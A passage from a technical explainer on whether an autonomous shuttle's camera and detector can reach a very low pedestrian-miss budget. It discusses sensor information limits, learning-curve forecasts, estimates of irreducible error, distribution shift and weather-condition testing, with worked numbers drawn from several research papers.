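The makers could move the threshold so that the rule again misses only one man in two million. It would then falsely detect a man in about one of every 70 pictures of an empty street. At ten pictures a second, the shuttle would brake unnecessarily about every seven seconds. Combining four pictures would restore the original error rate if the noise in each were independent, but the shuttle would have to start taking them earlier, when the man covers fewer pixels. If the coat were exactly as bright as the asphalt, d would be zero, and combining more pictures would not help.

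A real detector has a harder task because it does not know where the man is. At each additional position it checks, noise or a wet patch of road can resemble him. Yuille and colleagues show that when the number of such distractors grows too quickly with the size of the problem, one of them will probably look more like the target than the target does.

### How much information a decision needs

A vehicle only needs information about its surroundings that affects what it should do. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) describes a drone that has to fly between obstacles. If the same manoeuvre always avoids them, the drone can get through with a very poor sensor. But if the position of the gaps varies, a poor sensor may limit how safely the drone can fly, whatever software it uses.

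Majumdar and colleagues calculate this limit from two quantities. They give each outcome a reward between 0 and 1, and let R⊥ be the highest average reward the robot can earn by choosing an action without looking. I(o; s) is the *mutual information* between the sensor's observation o and the true state of the world s. It measures in bits how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the state, on average. The *task-relevant information potential* τ of the sensor is then

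τ = the largest p between 0 and 1 for which D(p‖R⊥) ≤ I(o; s)

where

D(p‖q) = p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. For a single decision, Majumdar and colleagues prove that no policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) can achieve an average reward above τ.

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and only one side is free, with each side equally likely. The robot would succeed half the time by guessing. If its sensor supplies 0.1 bit of information, the largest p that satisfies the condition is 0.684, so no policy can choose correctly more than about 68 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, the robot would need a sensor that supplies at least 0.92 bit.

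For a series of decisions, Majumdar and colleagues start with the last one and work backwards. They tested the method on three simulated problems:

- **Lava.** A robot has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava. There are five possible positions, and a sensor reports the robot's own position with errors. The sequence left, right, right reaches the goal from every starting position and earns an average total of 3.425 without any sensing. With a sensor that gave no information, the calculated ceiling was 3.5, so it lay only slightly above what the robot could achieve. Computing the ceiling took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the exact best policy.
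- **Catching a ball.** The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so there is no good way to catch it blind. The robot earns nothing if it is half a metre or more away from the ball horizontally. A controller with a perfect sensor earned more than the calculated ceiling for a sensor whose typical error in that distance was half a metre. The noisy sensor is therefore a real handicap, which no controller can overcome.
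- **Avoiding obstacles.** A robot chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders, using a sensor that measures distances along a few rays. With five rays, the ceiling on the probability of a safe passage was 0.79, at 95 percent confidence. A neural network with 50 rays achieved about 0.86. This proves that the 50-ray sensor is better for this task than the five-ray sensor can be with any software.

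A buyer could use the result for the five-ray sensor to justify paying for the better sensor without testing every possible program for the cheaper one. But the method needs far more computation over longer periods because it goes through every sequence of actions. If the shuttle decides ten times a second whether to brake, there are about a billion possible sequences in three seconds.

The choice of reward also matters. Suppose there is a pedestrian in the shuttle's path on half of its approaches to a crossing. On one approach in 1,000, spray covers the lens and the picture is the same whether or not anyone is there. On the rest, the picture shows whether anyone is there. The camera then supplies 0.999 bit out of 1. If a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the bound implies an error rate of at least about one in 15,000 approaches. The true minimum is one in 2,000, because the shuttle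 has to guess when the lens is covered and guesses wrongly half the time. Both error rates are far above one in two million, even though the camera supplies 99.9 percent of the information.

However, the shuttle can also stop whenever the lens is covered. With this policy, it misses nobody and stops needlessly on one approach in 2,000. The makers might therefore give a needless stop a reward of 0.999 and a collision a reward of 0. A shuttle that always stops would then earn 0.9995 on average without using its camera. The upper bound on average reward would be 1 for any sensor that supplies more than about 0.0007 bit, so it would no longer rule out any realistic camera.

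The shuttle can deal with spray by stopping, because its software can recognise a covered lens. Stopping does not help if a man's coat makes the camera image look like one of an empty street. To stop for him, the shuttle would have to stop for every image of an empty street, so it would never move.

### Tasks that are possible but too hard to compute

Even if the sensors record enough information, extracting it may take too much computing. For the road problem, Yuille and Coughlan describe a search that checks each candidate path at regular intervals and drops those with low scores. If on average less than one false path survives from each block of segments to the next, the search effort grows only in proportion to the length of the road.

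For other problems, a solution sometimes exists that no known efficient algorithm can find. *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová, 2018) examines one in which an observer has to work out which hidden group each member of a network belongs to, using only the links between members. When the links carry too little information, nobody can do better than guess. When they carry a lot, known algorithms achieve the best possible accuracy. Between the two there can be a *hard phase*, in which an observer with unlimited time would do better than guessing but known efficient algorithms do not.

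Whether the hard phase exists depends on details that look minor. It is absent with two or three equivalent groups and always occurs with five or more. With four, it depends on how many links the members have and whether links are more common within groups or between them. With two groups of unequal size whose members have the same average number of links, the hard phase appears if the smaller group contains less than about 21 percent of the members. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues also describe a *hybrid-hard phase*, in which efficient algorithms do better than guessing but do not reach the best possible accuracy.

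A developer in the hybrid-hard phase would have a working detector that had stopped improving, and could easily blame the sensor by mistake. Nobody knows whether detecting pedestrians at night has such a phase, because real streets are far more complicated than these networks. "Hard" also means hard only for known algorithms, so someone may still find a better one.

### Telling whether tracking has succeeded

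The shuttle will usually track a pedestrian across many pictures. McCulloch and Nahum studied a simplified form of this problem, in which a target moves at random through a grid of sensors. At each step every sensor returns yes or no, and the sensor at the target's position is more likely than the others to return yes. An observer calculates a *posterior*, which gives the probability that the target is at each position, and updates it after every set of readings.

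In two dimensions, an observer with the correct model can always track the target in the long run, although the uncertainty about its position grows exponentially as the readings get noisier. In three dimensions, the observer can track the target only if the noise is below a threshold. In one set of simulations, sensors at empty positions returned yes half the time. An observer with the correct model could track the target once the sensor at its position returned yes about 80 percent of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed that this rate was 95 percent needed a true rate of about 82 percent.

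Tracking in three dimensions can fail in two ways. If the readings are too poor, or the observer gives them too little weight, the posterior spreads over the whole grid, and the observer can detect that the target is lost. If the observer gives the readings too much weight, the posterior can form a sharp peak in the wrong place, so a confident estimate at one moment does not prove that tracking has succeeded.

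The observer can still find out whether tracking is succeeding by watching the posterior for long enough. When tracking succeeds, the peak stays narrow and follows the same kind of random walk as the target. A false peak moves around faster. An observer who does not know how noisy the sensors are can try different assumptions until the posterior behaves this way. McCulloch and Nahum argue that, with enough data, this works whenever an observer with the correct model would have succeeded.

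The observer has to know the basic structure of the problem, though, including how the target moves and what kinds of error the sensors make. McCulloch and Nahum warn that the search may be impractical with too many unknown parameters, or too little data or computing power. The shuttle may see a pedestrian for only three seconds before it has to brake, which leaves little time to study how the estimate moves. The method is better suited to recordings, where the makers can check whether a track moved as a person would.

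### What an assessor can do with a limit

All these calculations need a model of the world and the sensor, and on a real street both are uncertain. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the sensor model is accurate and leave inaccurate models to future work. They suggest finding the worst case by searching a family of possible models for the one with the lowest ceiling. An assessor who wants to reject a design needs the plausible camera model with the highest ceiling instead. If even that ceiling is below the requirement, the makers cannot save the design by disputing the details of the model.

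The limits also describe averages. In the dark-coat example, an ideal detector misses a low-contrast man once in 5,000 encounters. If one pedestrian in 1,000 has contrast this low and the detector almost never misses anyone else, the average miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷. That is within the budget, but people in dark coats face a miss rate 400 times the permitted average, so the makers need a separate limit for them.

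The design will fail if the ceiling lies below the requirement and the model is right, but it may still fail if the ceiling lies above the requirement, because the ceiling may be higher than anything achievable or because nobody knows a program that comes close to it. In the obstacle problem, the neural networks stayed below the ceilings for their own sensors, and the ceilings alone were not enough to determine how much of the shortfall better software would remove. When the makers cannot write down a good enough model, they can try to estimate the irreducible error from recorded data.

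### Whether cameras alone are enough

Majumdar and colleagues contrast Tesla, which favours cameras alone for self-driving cars, with Waymo, which combines cameras with other sensors. They ask whether relying only on cameras sets a minimum collision rate that no software could get below. They leave the question open, and their test problems are far simpler than driving.

Adding a lidar to a camera cannot lower the best performance the system could achieve, because the software can ignore the lidar. But it raises that limit only if the lidar records something relevant that the camera does not. On a bright day, a camera may already record everything the shuttle needs to know about a pedestrian 8 metres away. At night, a lidar may add a great deal because it supplies its own light, unless the pedestrian's coat reflects too little of it.

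People drive mainly by eye, which is good evidence that the light reaching a driver contains enough information to drive as safely as people do. But it does not show that a particular camera records as much as a human eye does in the dark or against a low sun, or that software can extract the information as well as a brain can. And if the system must have a lower error rate than human drivers, their driving cannot show that light alone is sufficient.

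Road experience with either kind of car is limited evidence about whether cameras are enough. A good record for cars with many sensors does not show that they needed all of them. A crash by a camera-only car, even one that has been officially investigated, may have been caused by its software rather than a lack of information from its cameras. A camera-only car that met the required rate under the stated conditions would show that cameras are enough for those conditions. To show that they are not enough, someone would have to calculate an upper limit on performance with cameras alone and find that it is below the requirement. If a car with more sensors then performed better than that limit, it would also prove that the extra sensors were worth having, as the 50-ray sensor did in the obstacle problem.

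Whether a sensor carries enough information can also depend on the operational design domain. A camera that is good enough for a shuttle at 20 km/h on lit streets may not be for a car at motorway speed on an unlit road, because the car has to recognise a pedestrian from much further away, where the pedestrian covers fewer pixels.

For the unlit stretch, the shuttle's makers could begin by spending an evening measuring the contrast between wet asphalt and a colleague in a dark coat standing 8 metres from the camera. With 5,000 pixels and a threshold halfway between "coat" and "asphalt", one picture is enough only if the coat differs from the road by at least 0.14 times the noise in a pixel. If the measured difference is 0.05 times the noise, the makers would need about eight pictures with independent noise, all taken from 8 metres or closer, when it is too late to stop. They would then have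 good reason to price a thermal camera before collecting more training images.

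## Forecasting from early results whether the target can be reached

If the contrast measurement does not rule out the camera, the shuttle's makers can train a first detector and see how its error rate falls as they add recordings. Engineers often describe such a *learning curve* with the formula

error = a · n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images, a sets the scale, b determines how quickly the error falls, and c is the floor, which remains however many images the makers add. To find a, b and c, they train the same network on several subsets of their recordings, measure each version on the same test images, and pick the values that bring the curve closest to the results. If the target is above the floor, the amount of data they need is

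n = (a / (target − c))^(1/b)

If the target is at or below the floor, more data of the same kind will never be enough.

### Two curves through the same points

Suppose the detector gets 2 percent of test images wrong after training on 10,000 images and 1 percent after training on 100,000, and the makers want 0.01 percent. (The shuttle's budget of one miss in two million encounters is 200 times lower, but it is counted per encounter, and the detector gets several images of each pedestrian.) If the error has no floor, each tenfold increase in data halves it. But a curve with a floor of 0.2 percent also passes through both points.

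| Training images | Error with no floor | Error with a floor of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.50% | 0.56% |
| 10 million | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| 100 million | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Images needed for 0.01% | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | No number is enough |

One camera recording ten images a second would take about 1,400 years to collect 4.4 × 10¹¹ images. On either curve, then, this network will not reach the target through data alone. If there is no floor, a method that learns faster might reach it with the same camera. If the floor comes from the camera, the makers have to replace the camera or add another sensor.

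Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, and any floor from zero to just under 1 percent fits both of them exactly. A third measurement, at one million images, would need about 65,000 independent test images to separate 0.50 from 0.56 percent by two standard errors, even if the first two error rates were known exactly. A floor as small as 0.005 percent, half the target, would multiply the data needed to reach the target by nine, but it would raise the error at one million images only from 0.500 to 0.501 percent.

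Chance variation in the early results has a similar effect. On a test set of 10,000 images, a measured error rate of 1 percent has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Under the curve without a floor, reaching the target takes 4.3 × 10¹⁰ images if the true rate is 0.9 percent and 7.3 × 10¹², about 170 times as many, if it is 1.1 percent.

### Ordering data by the curve

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, studied how well teams can use such forecasts to decide how much data to order. Their seven combinations of data set and task covered naming the object in a photograph, detecting objects and labelling every part of a street scene. In each simulation, the team began with 10 or 20 percent of the data, fitted a curve to results from small subsets, and ordered as many images as the curve indicated it would need. If the network still fell short of its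 target score, the team refitted the curve and ordered again, up to a limit of one, three or five rounds. To save computing, Mahmood and colleagues estimated the network's score after each order by linear interpolation between scores they had already measured, instead of retraining the network.

One study compared four families of curve: the power law, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root. On ImageNet, a network needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The largest error was slightly more than the 300,000 additional images actually required. The learning curve is nearly flat at this stage, so a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the estimated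 number of images.

The best-fitting curve was not always the best guide to how much data to order. When fitted to results from only a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent predicted later accuracy with a typical error of 3 percentage points, compared with 24 for the power law. But using it, the team would have ordered about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times as many as needed. The other three families of curves usually underestimated the amount of data needed, and with a single round of ordering they led to too little data for every task but one.

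Mahmood and colleagues recommend aiming above the target by a margin that would have been large enough on an earlier project. With this margin and five rounds of collection, using the three optimistic families of curves led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum data. A team with only one round left can use the estimates from the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves as the ends of a range. For a detector of objects in street scenes, starting from a tenth of the data, this range contained the true requirement 88 percent of the time, but on average it ran from about half the true requirement to 31 times the true requirement.

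In these simulations, the networks could reach every target with the data available, so the results help a team budget for a feasible task but don't test whether a forecast can reveal an infeasible one. The scores were also far from safety-critical rates, where the tolerance for error is much smaller. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fitted curves to small training runs and checked them on larger ones. A simple curve based on computing power alone was wrong by an average of about 4 percentage points for ImageNet and 0.16 points for images from Waymo's cars. The Waymo forecast is accurate by most standards, but its error is still 16 times the 0.01 percent that the shuttle's makers are hoping for.

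### How far better methods have moved the curve

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, made the same kind of forecast for a network that takes a camera image, the car's motion and a navigation command, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. They scored it by the distance between the end of that path and where the human driver had gone. They fitted curves to results from up to 2,048 hours of driving, then calculated how many hours the network would need to match the accuracy they had measured with 8,192 hours.

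| Manoeuvre | Forecast hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 4,793 | 8,192 |
| Lane keeping | 4,931 | 8,192 |
| Lane changes | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Turns | 2,789 | 8,192 |

Most of the forecasts were too optimistic, although they extrapolated to only four times as much data. To get from 100,000 images to 4.4 × 10¹¹, the shuttle's makers would have to extrapolate to more than four million times as much. They would do better to forecast the error after the next doubling of their data, write the figure down before training, and compare it with the detector's measured error. If the measured error is repeatedly higher than the forecast, the curve is flattening sooner than they assumed.

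Using all their results, Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the path error by 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, by 3 percent 29,000, and by 5 percent 273,000. Their fitted floor implies that more data could not reduce the error by more than about 7 percent. But when they replaced the part of the network that processes images with one about twice the size, the network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, 63 percent less data. A fitted curve and its floor therefore describe only one network trained in one way, and the irreducible error may be much lower than c.

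*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), one of two Waymo reports on larger models, describes 84 models trained on 447,000 hours of driving to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move. The models received positions and speeds that perception had already worked out, so the results concern the steps after perception. The error fell steadily as computing power increased, and a curve with a floor fitted the results much better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues could not say whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic, limited or overlapping training data, or information lost between perception and prediction.

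In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that combine lidar, radar and cameras on up to 50 million examples, each from a different ten-second stretch of driving. A program that could use both earlier and later frames labelled the objects in most of the examples. Larger models and more data always reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. They suspect that more data helped less and less because the automatic labels contain errors and much driving looks alike. If the labels are to blame, better ones could reduce the lowest error a detector can reach.

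Their largest model set a record on Waymo's public benchmark. Its average precision (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) was 86.3 for cyclists, 6.4 points above the best comparable earlier detector, and 81.4 for pedestrians, a gain of only 1.3 points. On a stricter score that also checks which way a person is facing, enlarging the model from 25 million to 96 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) raised the pedestrian result from 46 to 67, but enlarging it again to 483 million raised the result only to 75. The shuttle's on-board computer may be too weak for a model of that size, but some of the gain carries over to smaller ones. A 25-million-parameter detector that learned from the largest model's outputs scored 4.7 percent better than one trained only on human labels.

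Neither average precision nor path error converts into misses per encounter, so these results cannot show how close any detector is to the shuttle's budget. They do show that changing the model or the labels can shift a curve substantially. The choice of recordings also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly chosen ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) claims that the curve also changes when models learn to predict how the scene will develop as well as what the driver did.

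Lower error on recordings does not always make a vehicle drive better. When Naumann and colleagues used their networks to steer a simulated car on two motorway routes, the average distance between failures stopped improving at about one kilometre, after only 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to the car drifting into positions that human drivers had never recorded. Baniodeh and colleagues found that simulated failures kept falling as they used more computing power. However, they counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver, so fewer failures need not mean fewer collisions.

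### Estimating the error that no method can remove

The makers can also try to estimate the irreducible error without training a detector. For a yes-or-no question, the best possible rule picks the likelier answer for each image, so its probability of error is that of the less likely answer. If p is the probability that an image shows a pedestrian, given its pixels, then

irreducible error = average of min(p, 1 − p) over all images

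An image with p = 0.9 contributes 0.1 to the average, and an image whose label is certain contributes 0. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) turned this formula into an estimation method by asking many people to label each image and using the share who say "yes" as p.

If the values of p were exact, the estimate from n images would lie within √(ln(2/δ) / 8n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.7 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.01 points at the same confidence, the makers would need 46 million images. The margin covers the worst case, and the estimate is usually much closer when most images are clear.

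With only one labeller per image, p is always 0 or 1, so the estimated error is zero however ambiguous the images are. More labellers reduce this bias, and Ishida and colleagues can remove it completely if they also know which answer is more likely for each image and if the errors in p average out to zero.

Ishida and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, using labels from about 50 people for each test image. The researchers regrouped the ten categories into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows an animal. On all four questions, a recent network made fewer errors than the supposedly irreducible minimum. This happened because the network was scored against the original labels, which were made under easier conditions. Those labels came from searches for full-size photographs, and people then checked the shrunken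 versions. The 50 labellers saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among all ten categories, so they were less certain. When the network was scored against their labels instead, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

On a second set, of small grey pictures of clothing, the estimated minimum was 3.48 percent and a network's error was 3.85 percent. A developer could conclude from these figures that little room for improvement remains. At the error rates the shuttle needs, the method is much less informative:

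- **Careless answers.** Suppose every image is perfectly clear, but each labeller presses the wrong button once in 1,000 images. The estimated minimum would be about 0.1 percent, ten times the 0.01 percent target. The correction for noisy labels does not help, because when the true p is 0 or 1, mistakes can push it only one way and never average out.
- **Unanimous mistakes.** If a man in a dark coat leaves no visible trace in the image, all 50 labellers will say that the street is empty. The estimate counts this image as perfectly clear, although every rule that trusts it will miss him. To catch such cases, the makers need to know from another source who was in the street, for instance by placing a colleague there.
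- **Missing scenes.** Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a scene so dark that the best rule can only guess. These scenes alone contribute 0.005 percent, half the target. A random test set of 10,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them.

Even an exact value for the irreducible error would only partly settle whether the target can be reached. Yellamraju, Hepp and Boutin (2018), in *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems*, point out that two tasks can have the same irreducible error even if a straight line separates the classes in one and the other needs a very convoluted boundary. They know of no good general method for judging a task's difficulty from training data. They suggest comparing any elaborate detector with detectors that need very little computation, which reduce each image to a single number by a random formula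 and apply a threshold. If the elaborate detector does no better, it is badly suited to the task. In some cases the simple detectors already reach the irreducible error, so no more sophisticated method can improve on them.

### What human performance proves

Human drivers find pedestrians at night, which is good evidence that the light carries enough information, but not that the shuttle's camera records it or that software can extract it. It also doesn't show how long software will take to catch up with people, which took 46 years for the cups in Papert's 1966 plan.

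Drivers and the camera also operate under different conditions. The makers may have mounted the camera where spray and glare reach it. Drivers can move their heads, slow down when they are unsure, and expect people to cross near a bus stop. Their accident record reflects these behaviours and also depends on pedestrians who see the car coming and step back. It therefore does not measure how often drivers fail to see someone, and it is not evidence that anyone achieves one miss in two million encounters.

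These objections weaken the argument considerably if it relies on people driving the route. They weaken it less if people watch the shuttle's own recordings, because the viewers have only the information that the camera captured. The CIFAR-10 result shows that limiting what people see can matter, since labellers were less certain when they saw only the shrunken pictures.

Suppose the detector has missed 40 of 10,000 pedestrians whose positions the makers know from another source. The makers could cut a short clip of each miss, ending when the shuttle is 8 metres away, and mix these with several hundred clips of empty streets so that viewers cannot succeed by always answering "yes". If the viewers find 38 of the 40 pedestrians and rarely report anyone in the empty clips, the recordings contain enough information to detect nearly all the pedestrians the detector missed. Better software could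 then remove most of the 0.4 percent miss rate.

The two pedestrians whom nobody found are harder to interpret, since a program might still detect them. They make up 0.02 percent of the encounters, which is 400 times the shuttle's budget. Tests with human viewers can therefore show that a detector has plenty of room to improve, but not that it could improve enough. The viewers' failures don't show that the task is infeasible, especially if the shuttle also has a lidar or a thermal camera, which provides information that human eyes can't receive.

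### Predicting accuracy in a new place

All these forecasts assume that the detector will encounter the same kinds of scene as in the tests. Suppose a second town wants the shuttle and sends the makers thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. The makers want to know the detector's error rate there before they agree to anything.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that a detector's error rate in a new place cannot be estimated from unlabeled images without assumptions about how that place differs from the original one. For example, suppose 1 percent of images in each of two towns contain a dim upright shape that the detector always classifies as a litter bin. If the shape is a person in 1 out of 100 of these images in the first town and 1 out of 10 in the second, these mistakes add 0.01 percentage points to the error rate in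 the first town and 0.1 in the second. The images from the two towns can look exactly alike, so analyzing the images alone cannot reveal this difference.

The makers can calculate the error rate in the second town if they make an assumption about how it differs from the first. They might assume *covariate shift*, in which the mix of scenes is different but any given image is as likely to show a pedestrian as in the first town. They must then also assume that every kind of scene in the second town occurs in the first. Or they might assume *label shift*, in which pedestrians are more or less common but look the same as before. In either case, they can reweight their existing test results to match the second town. But Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same images fit both assumptions and the two calculations give different error rates. The makers would have to know something about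 the town itself to choose between the assumptions.

Garg and colleagues also developed a practical method, *average thresholded confidence*, which uses the confidence score that a network usually attaches to each answer. The makers first choose a threshold using labelled test images from the original place, so that the share of images scoring below it equals the detector's error rate. If the detector is wrong on 2 percent of these images, the threshold is the score that 2 percent of them fall below. The makers then apply the same threshold to images from the second town. If 5 percent of those images score below it, they forecast an error rate of 5 percent.

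Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers under many kinds of change in the data. On newer photographs that other researchers had collected in much the same way as ImageNet, its forecasts were wrong by 0.8 percentage points on average. For blurred or otherwise degraded ImageNet pictures, the average error was 4.9 points. It rose to between 7 and 18 points when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups of a known category, such as dog breeds that the network had not seen in training. Competing methods did worse on these subgroups, with average errors mostly between 20 and 30 points.

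For the shuttle, people in unfamiliar winter clothing or with unusual wheelchairs might be such subgroups. The detector may give wrong answers about them with high confidence, and the method counts high-confidence answers as correct. A forecast that jumps from 2 to 10 percent would still be a good reason to delay the service in the second town, but an unchanged forecast would be weak evidence that the service is safe. The makers can estimate the error rate directly by labelling some of the recordings. If the rate in the second town is 5 percent, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen images would give an estimate accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, without any assumption about how the towns differ.

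## Mapping the conditions in which perception fails

An error rate for the second town would still be an average over dry afternoons and wet nights. The shuttle's detector may meet the budget easily by day but fall far short in rain after dark, and the average would then not match its error rate in either condition.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, compared detectors on a test track in Virginia that can make its own rain. A car drove towards a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian in four conditions, and five off-the-shelf detectors processed 1,231 of its camera images. For each image, the researchers multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between the box it drew and the true one, which gives a score y between 0 and 1. The *perception characteristics distance* (PCD) is the greatest distance at which the score is likely enough to be high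 enough:

PCD = the largest distance x for which P(y > y_min) > p_min

The user chooses both thresholds. Suppose that at 30 metres the average score is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and y_min is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, 84 percent of them exceed 0.5, so the object is within range if the user requires 80 percent, but not 90. Jiang and colleagues estimate the average score with a smooth curve over distance, and look for the distances at which the scatter changes. To compare detectors, they average the PCD over many pairs of thresholds. The table gives this average in metres, first for the car and then for the pedestrian.

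| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 / 25.3 | 57.2 / 18.7 | 3.8 / 4.6 | 4.8 / 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 / 22.4 | 86.6 / 12.6 | 29.6 / 14.1 | 34.3 / 10.2 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 / 13.5 | 52.4 / 8.0 | 23.8 / 6.0 | 32.2 / 3.0 |
| DyHead | 71.0 / 22.4 | 66.0 / 20.8 | 21.5 / 10.1 | 37.1 / 5.5 |
| GLIP | 60.2 / 27.4 | 42.6 / 34.5 | 37.3 / 24.2 | 34.3 / 13.6 |

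For the car, Deformable DETR has the longest range on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, and the reverse is true of GLIP. Deformable DETR's range averages 43 metres over the four conditions and GLIP's averages 44, so a buyer who saw only the averages would think them equally good.

Street lamps helped four of the five detectors with the car, but all five had a shorter detection range for the pedestrian dummy. The dummy wore a plastic poncho, which had produced a bright "halo" in pilot tests, and the lamps may have made the dummy stand out less. One dummy is not enough to show that lamps do harm, but the shuttle's makers should test a lamp before they ask the town to light the dark stretch.

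These ranges are far too uncertain to use as safety limits. The detectors had no extra training for the track, and they had to return their most likely box in every image, so the test did not penalise false alarms. The paper gives the rain rate as 64 mm an hour in one place and as 20 and 40 mm an hour in another. The shuttle would also need a p_min of 0.9999995, and a bell curve fitted to about 300 images per condition cannot reliably estimate the probability of events that rare.

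It is still convenient to express the result as a range, because a range can be converted into a speed from which the vehicle can stop in time. The shuttle needs a reliable range of 8 metres at 20 km/h. If that range falls to 4 metres on rainy nights, the shuttle can still stop in time from 13 km/h.

### Varying conditions singly and together

To map the shuttle's performance, its makers first list factors that could affect perception, such as light, rain, clothing, background and how much of the pedestrian is visible. Hoss and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any fault, requires developers to identify triggering conditions, which they can use as test scenarios. The makers vary each factor from a good baseline to find where performance drops, then vary the factors together.

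They need the second step because two harmless changes can combine into a dangerous one. In the earlier dark-coat calculation, suppose light rain reduces the man's contrast with the asphalt by 30 percent, or a parked car hides half of him. (These figures are invented too.)

| Condition | Error rate of the best rule | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 |
| Half hidden | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6 |
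| Both | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 465 |

A team that tested only one factor at a time would approve both rain and parked cars.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested every combination of conditions for a small problem. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, varying cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 drives. Another 1,056 drives added harsher weather, more obstacles and altered signs. Five detectors processed each approach. The combined system passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stayed at or above that level.

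Many drives passed. Fog and a low sun or darkness had the largest effect of the weather factors. Vassilev and colleagues describe several failures in detail:

| Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly in front of the sign | about 0 | under 13.6 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.6 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
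| Heaviest rain, fog, low sun, tree partly in front of the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |

The ambulance by itself caused most of the delay on the rainy night, though anyone who saw only that case might blame the rain and darkness. The rain and darkness did make detection less steady. Confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three metres later and only then passed the threshold. Bad weather is a poor guide to where perception fails, because confidence at the stopping distance was far higher with a tree in the heaviest rain than with an ambulance on a clear day.

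The test by Vassilev and colleagues is too lenient in the rain because they judged the rainy drives by the dry stopping distance. They calculate that a car at 30 mph needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt. A map of failures has to include both effects of rain, which shortens the distance at which a system detects objects and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the detectors detected the sign with high confidence from 28 metres to about 12, missed it at 10 metres and detected it again at 7. At 25 mph, all five gave it a confidence near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. The detectors' outputs agreed throughout, so a monitor that checked for disagreement would not have raised an alarm. All five were trained on the same dataset of general photographs,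 which may be why they shared the weakness. A detector trained on road scenes might do better.

The simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur, and the two real drives confirm that such failures occur but do not show how often. Vassilev and colleagues consider the "combinatorial explosion" of their full grid a more basic limitation, because it kept them from testing more factors or finer steps.

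Five factors with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If one test drive takes three minutes, the shuttle's makers can test every combination once in 51 hours. Ten factors give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each of them once would take six years of driving day and night.

The makers can instead choose a subset. Changing one of the five factors at a time takes 16 drives: the baseline and three other levels of each factor. A well-chosen set of 16 drives can include every pair of levels of any two factors, so it would test light rain together with a half-hidden pedestrian. But any three factors have 64 combinations, and 16 drives can include at most a quarter of them, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and a parked van are combined.

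### Predicting failures by place

The shuttle has an advantage over most vehicles because it always drives the same three kilometres. Whatever causes detection errors at one corner will probably be there again the next day, even if nobody has listed it as a factor.

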